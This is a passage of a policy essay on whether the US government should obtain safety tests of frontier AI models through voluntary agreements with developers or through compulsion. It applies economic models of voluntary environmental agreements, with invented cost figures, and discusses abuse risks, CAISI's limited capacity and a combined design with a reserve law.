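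A government could misuse the power to test models. It might delay the product of a company that had criticised the president, or search a developer's records for something unrelated to safety. Grabow, of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how the Defense Production Act grew from a limited wartime tool into a general means of intervening in the economy.

Officials could also go easy on companies they like. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said CAISI staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more attention and money. The critics have the better case while CAISI isn't publishing its reports, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone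 has changed a finding.

The usual reply is that narrow triggers and court review can limit abuse. Anthropic's draft bill takes this furthest by requiring officials to get a judge's approval to halt a model. The trigger for a testing order could be a developer's refusal to give access to a model that had crossed a published threshold. The law could also bar officials from using what they learned for anything except safety. Court review is less dependable in an emergency. Two courts reached opposite conclusions on whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic, and each took longer than an emergency would allow. A clear trigger helps because it leaves a judge less to decide.

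The risk of abuse exists even without compulsory testing. Officials can already pressure a developer through export controls and government contracts, and a company that gives in to an informal request has no order to challenge in court. A narrow testing law could leave officials with less room for abuse than they have now, provided it also stopped them from using other powers to force a test.

### When refusal would bring something worse

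A middle view is that agreements work when a developer expects something worse if it refuses. The economists Segerson and Miceli modelled this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) for polluters that agree to clean up because a legislature might otherwise force them to.

In the simplest form of the model, accepting a test costs a developer v. If the developer refuses, there is a chance p that the government will compel it, at a cost of L. If the government does nothing, refusing costs nothing. The average cost of refusing is therefore p × L, and the developer accepts the test if

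v ≤ p × L

L covers everything compulsion would bring, including the compelled test, any longer delay, legal fees and fines. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) sets out a fuller version, which reduces to this one if the company has taken no steps of its own beforehand.

Here is an example with invented figures. A developer loses $20 million for each day it delays a launch, so a 30-day delay for testing costs it $600 million. If it refuses and the government compels it, it will lose $1.2 billion from a 60-day suspension and $300 million in legal fees and cancelled contracts, a total of $1.5 billion. It will accept the delay if it puts the chance of compulsion at 40 per cent or more, because 40 per cent of $1.5 billion is $600 million.

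| Chance of compulsion after a refusal (invented) | Average cost of refusing | Longest delay the developer would accept | What testers could do, on UK AISI's timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | $750 million | 37 days | Probing by experts as well as automatic tests |
| 40 per cent | $600 million | 30 days | The same, with less time to spare |
| 20 per cent | $300 million | 15 days | Automatic tests, with checks and a report |
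| 4 per cent | $60 million | 3 days | A quick automatic run, without full checks |

A less credible threat therefore leads to a weaker test. If the chance of compulsion were 20 per cent, the government could still announce that the developer had agreed to testing, but it would get only half the time it wanted. It could try to compensate by raising the penalty. If compulsion cost the developer $3 billion, a 20 per cent chance would again be enough to secure 30 days. But officials may hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty, and a developer that expects this will think compulsion less likely.

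Agreement is hardest to secure when a model is dangerous. Suppose the developer sees a one-in-five chance that a proper test will reveal something that costs it $2 billion. That adds an average of $400 million to the cost of such a test, whether voluntary or compelled, so v rises to $1 billion and L to $1.9 billion. The developer will now agree only if it puts the chance of compulsion at about 53 per cent or more. A 50 per cent chance would therefore not persuade it, though it would persuade a developer that was sure its model was safe.

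*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier version of their work, finds that a regulator and a single company can always reach an agreement that benefits both, but what the agreement achieves depends on how likely legislation is. The regulator may prefer a modest agreement to the cost and uncertainty of pushing for a law. The existence of an agreement is therefore weak evidence that its tests are good.

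### Does the theory fit?

The evidence from environmental policy mostly supports the model. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, report that earlier research found voluntary approaches most likely to meet their targets when the threat of costly regulation is strong. They describe the evidence from practice as limited but largely consistent with this. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* likewise reports that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly.

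It can be hard to tell which improvements were voluntary. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency set up the voluntary 33/50 programme to halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 1995. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* notes that some reductions were clearly due to mandatory rules under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Similarly, an AI developer could run a test because European law requires it, then offer the results to CAISI as a voluntary gesture.

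Effort in testing is harder to measure than emissions, so a threat of compulsion may secure what officials can see, such as days of access, without securing thorough elicitation. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) points out that threats raise problems that financial rewards don't. The legal scholar Inaraja Vera (2025) goes further in *Voluntary Regulation*, arguing that voluntary regulation can be particularly valuable by itself and that a mandatory rule in the background has downsides. In AI testing, engineers might become more guarded if they think officials will use their answers to justify an order.

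Ball and Frazier rely on much the same logic as the model. They expect developers to accept voluntary tests partly because doing so is the best way to keep a mandatory system "off the table". But they also argue that the president has no clear authority to impose one. If developers believe that, the threat depends on Congress passing a law, which it had not done by early December.

The timing of the May 2026 agreements seems to fit the theory. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. This is weak evidence, though, because the companies and CAISI had probably been negotiating for much longer than a day.

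### What the formula leaves out

Concern for its reputation can make a developer accept a test without a legal threat. In the invented example, a developer that feared losing $600 million of business if the public learned of its refusal would agree even if p were zero. The same concern can make a developer refuse if it expects officials to publish a damaging result.

The formula also leaves out what rivals do. A 30-day delay is much more expensive if a competitor launches in the meantime. And if the government threatens to regulate the whole industry unless enough companies cooperate, each has some reason to leave cooperating to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that a group of companies may still join under such a threat while the rest free-ride. In pollution control, the companies that join can sometimes cut emissions enough to make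 up for those that don't, but testing some AI models doesn't make an untested one safer. Threatening each developer separately would avoid this problem.

Companies can also change p. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a polluter cleans up a little before negotiations start, so that the regulator has less to gain from fighting for a law. This weakens the threat, so the polluter gets an easier agreement and the public ends up worse off than if the polluter had waited. The result requires that the regulator can make a law more likely. If the regulator can only affect how strict the law is, the early clean-up makes no difference to the public overall. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the likelihood of a law as something lobbying can change.

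AI developers' recent promises could similarly make a testing law look less urgent to the new Congress, whatever the companies intend. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that signatories of its accord would form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps may well make models safer, but none of them gives government testers access to a model. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raises the possibility that governments use voluntary programmes as weak tools when political opposition rules out stronger ones.

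### Too few testers

The simple model assumes that the government can make good use of whatever access it gets, which is doubtful in the United States. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Mint's *AI oversight* gives UK AISI's annual budget as about £66 million. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits during its six days at OpenAI. At that price, 25 such investigations would use up CAISI's annual budget, leaving nothing for staff.

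CAISI also has no permanent director. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Hiring would still be difficult because companies can pay much more. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

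Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. In November, Senate appropriators proposed raising the budget of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, by about $77 million, an increase nearly eight times CAISI's annual funding. The money would help protect networks from a dangerous model, but CISA would not use it to test frontier models.

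The shortage of testers weakens both routes. A developer has less reason to fear a compulsory test if it thinks nobody is free to run one, so it will offer less by agreement. A new legal duty could make the shortage worse at first by bringing in more models than the testers could handle. If Congress passed a testing law without paying for testers, most of the extra access would go unused.

### Agreements with a law in reserve

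A combined system could begin with standing agreements that set out in advance how testers would access each developer's models, which version they would get, and who would answer their questions. In an emergency, officials would request access on those terms. If the developer had not provided it within, say, 48 hours, a law would let officials order it on the same terms, and a judge could review the order while testing continued.

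This would avoid an argument during the emergency about what "access" means. It would also make the threat more believable without a huge penalty. In the invented example, a 90 per cent chance of losing $700 million is an expected loss of $630 million, which is enough to secure the 30-day delay. A modest and nearly certain consequence is also harder to abuse than a vague one. In October, Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer can't easily tell from such a warning what it must do or what would happen if it didn't.

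The reserve power should apply only after a company refuses. Fleckinger and Glachant point out that if the government legislates first and negotiates afterwards, companies have no reason to agree to anything. Officials would also need to know that a model existed before they could ask for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This could give officials some warning of a sudden advance.

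The government could also arrange staff and computing power in advance. Wasil and colleagues propose a permanent AI emergency unit and written triggers for each response plan. The unit could pay outside evaluators and cloud companies a retainer to be available at short notice, much as the Pentagon secures ships through its sealift agreement. Evaluators already embedded at a developer could join the government's team on the first day of an emergency, if their contracts allowed it.

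Warnings also have to reach the right people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, the system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The paper proposes a similar channel for a government-run AI project, but private developers could use one as well.

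It also matters who pays the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund them, since companies now mostly test their own models or choose the outsiders who do. McEvoy and Stranlund's work on pollution gives some support to having the industry pay. They found that a voluntary agreement could be more efficient than a tax, but only if members paid for enforcement and the enforcer could either monitor them much better than the government could or punish them more heavily. Embedded evaluators might meet the monitoring condition, because they see more of a developer's work than CAISI does. The money would have to go through a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, so that no developer paid its own examiner.

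Liability protection would make agreement cheaper for the developer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer in the example sees a 42 per cent chance of compulsion, which would cost it $1.5 billion, so that refusing costs it $630 million on average. It would accept a delay that cost $600 million. But suppose it also expects any government test, voluntary or compelled, to cost it an average of $100 million because the testers might leak the model. Agreeing would then cost $700 million and refusing $672 million (42 per cent of $1.6 billion), so it would refuse. If the government promised to cover losses from leaks its testers caused, the costs would return to $600 million and $630 million, and the developer would agree.

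The government could also lower the cost by paying for the delay, but $600 million is 60 times CAISI's annual budget. Covering losses from leaks would be much cheaper in most years, although one bad leak could cost more than all the tests. A promise to cover every kind of harm would also give developers less reason to be careful, so it should exclude leaks through their own systems and harm the model causes after release.
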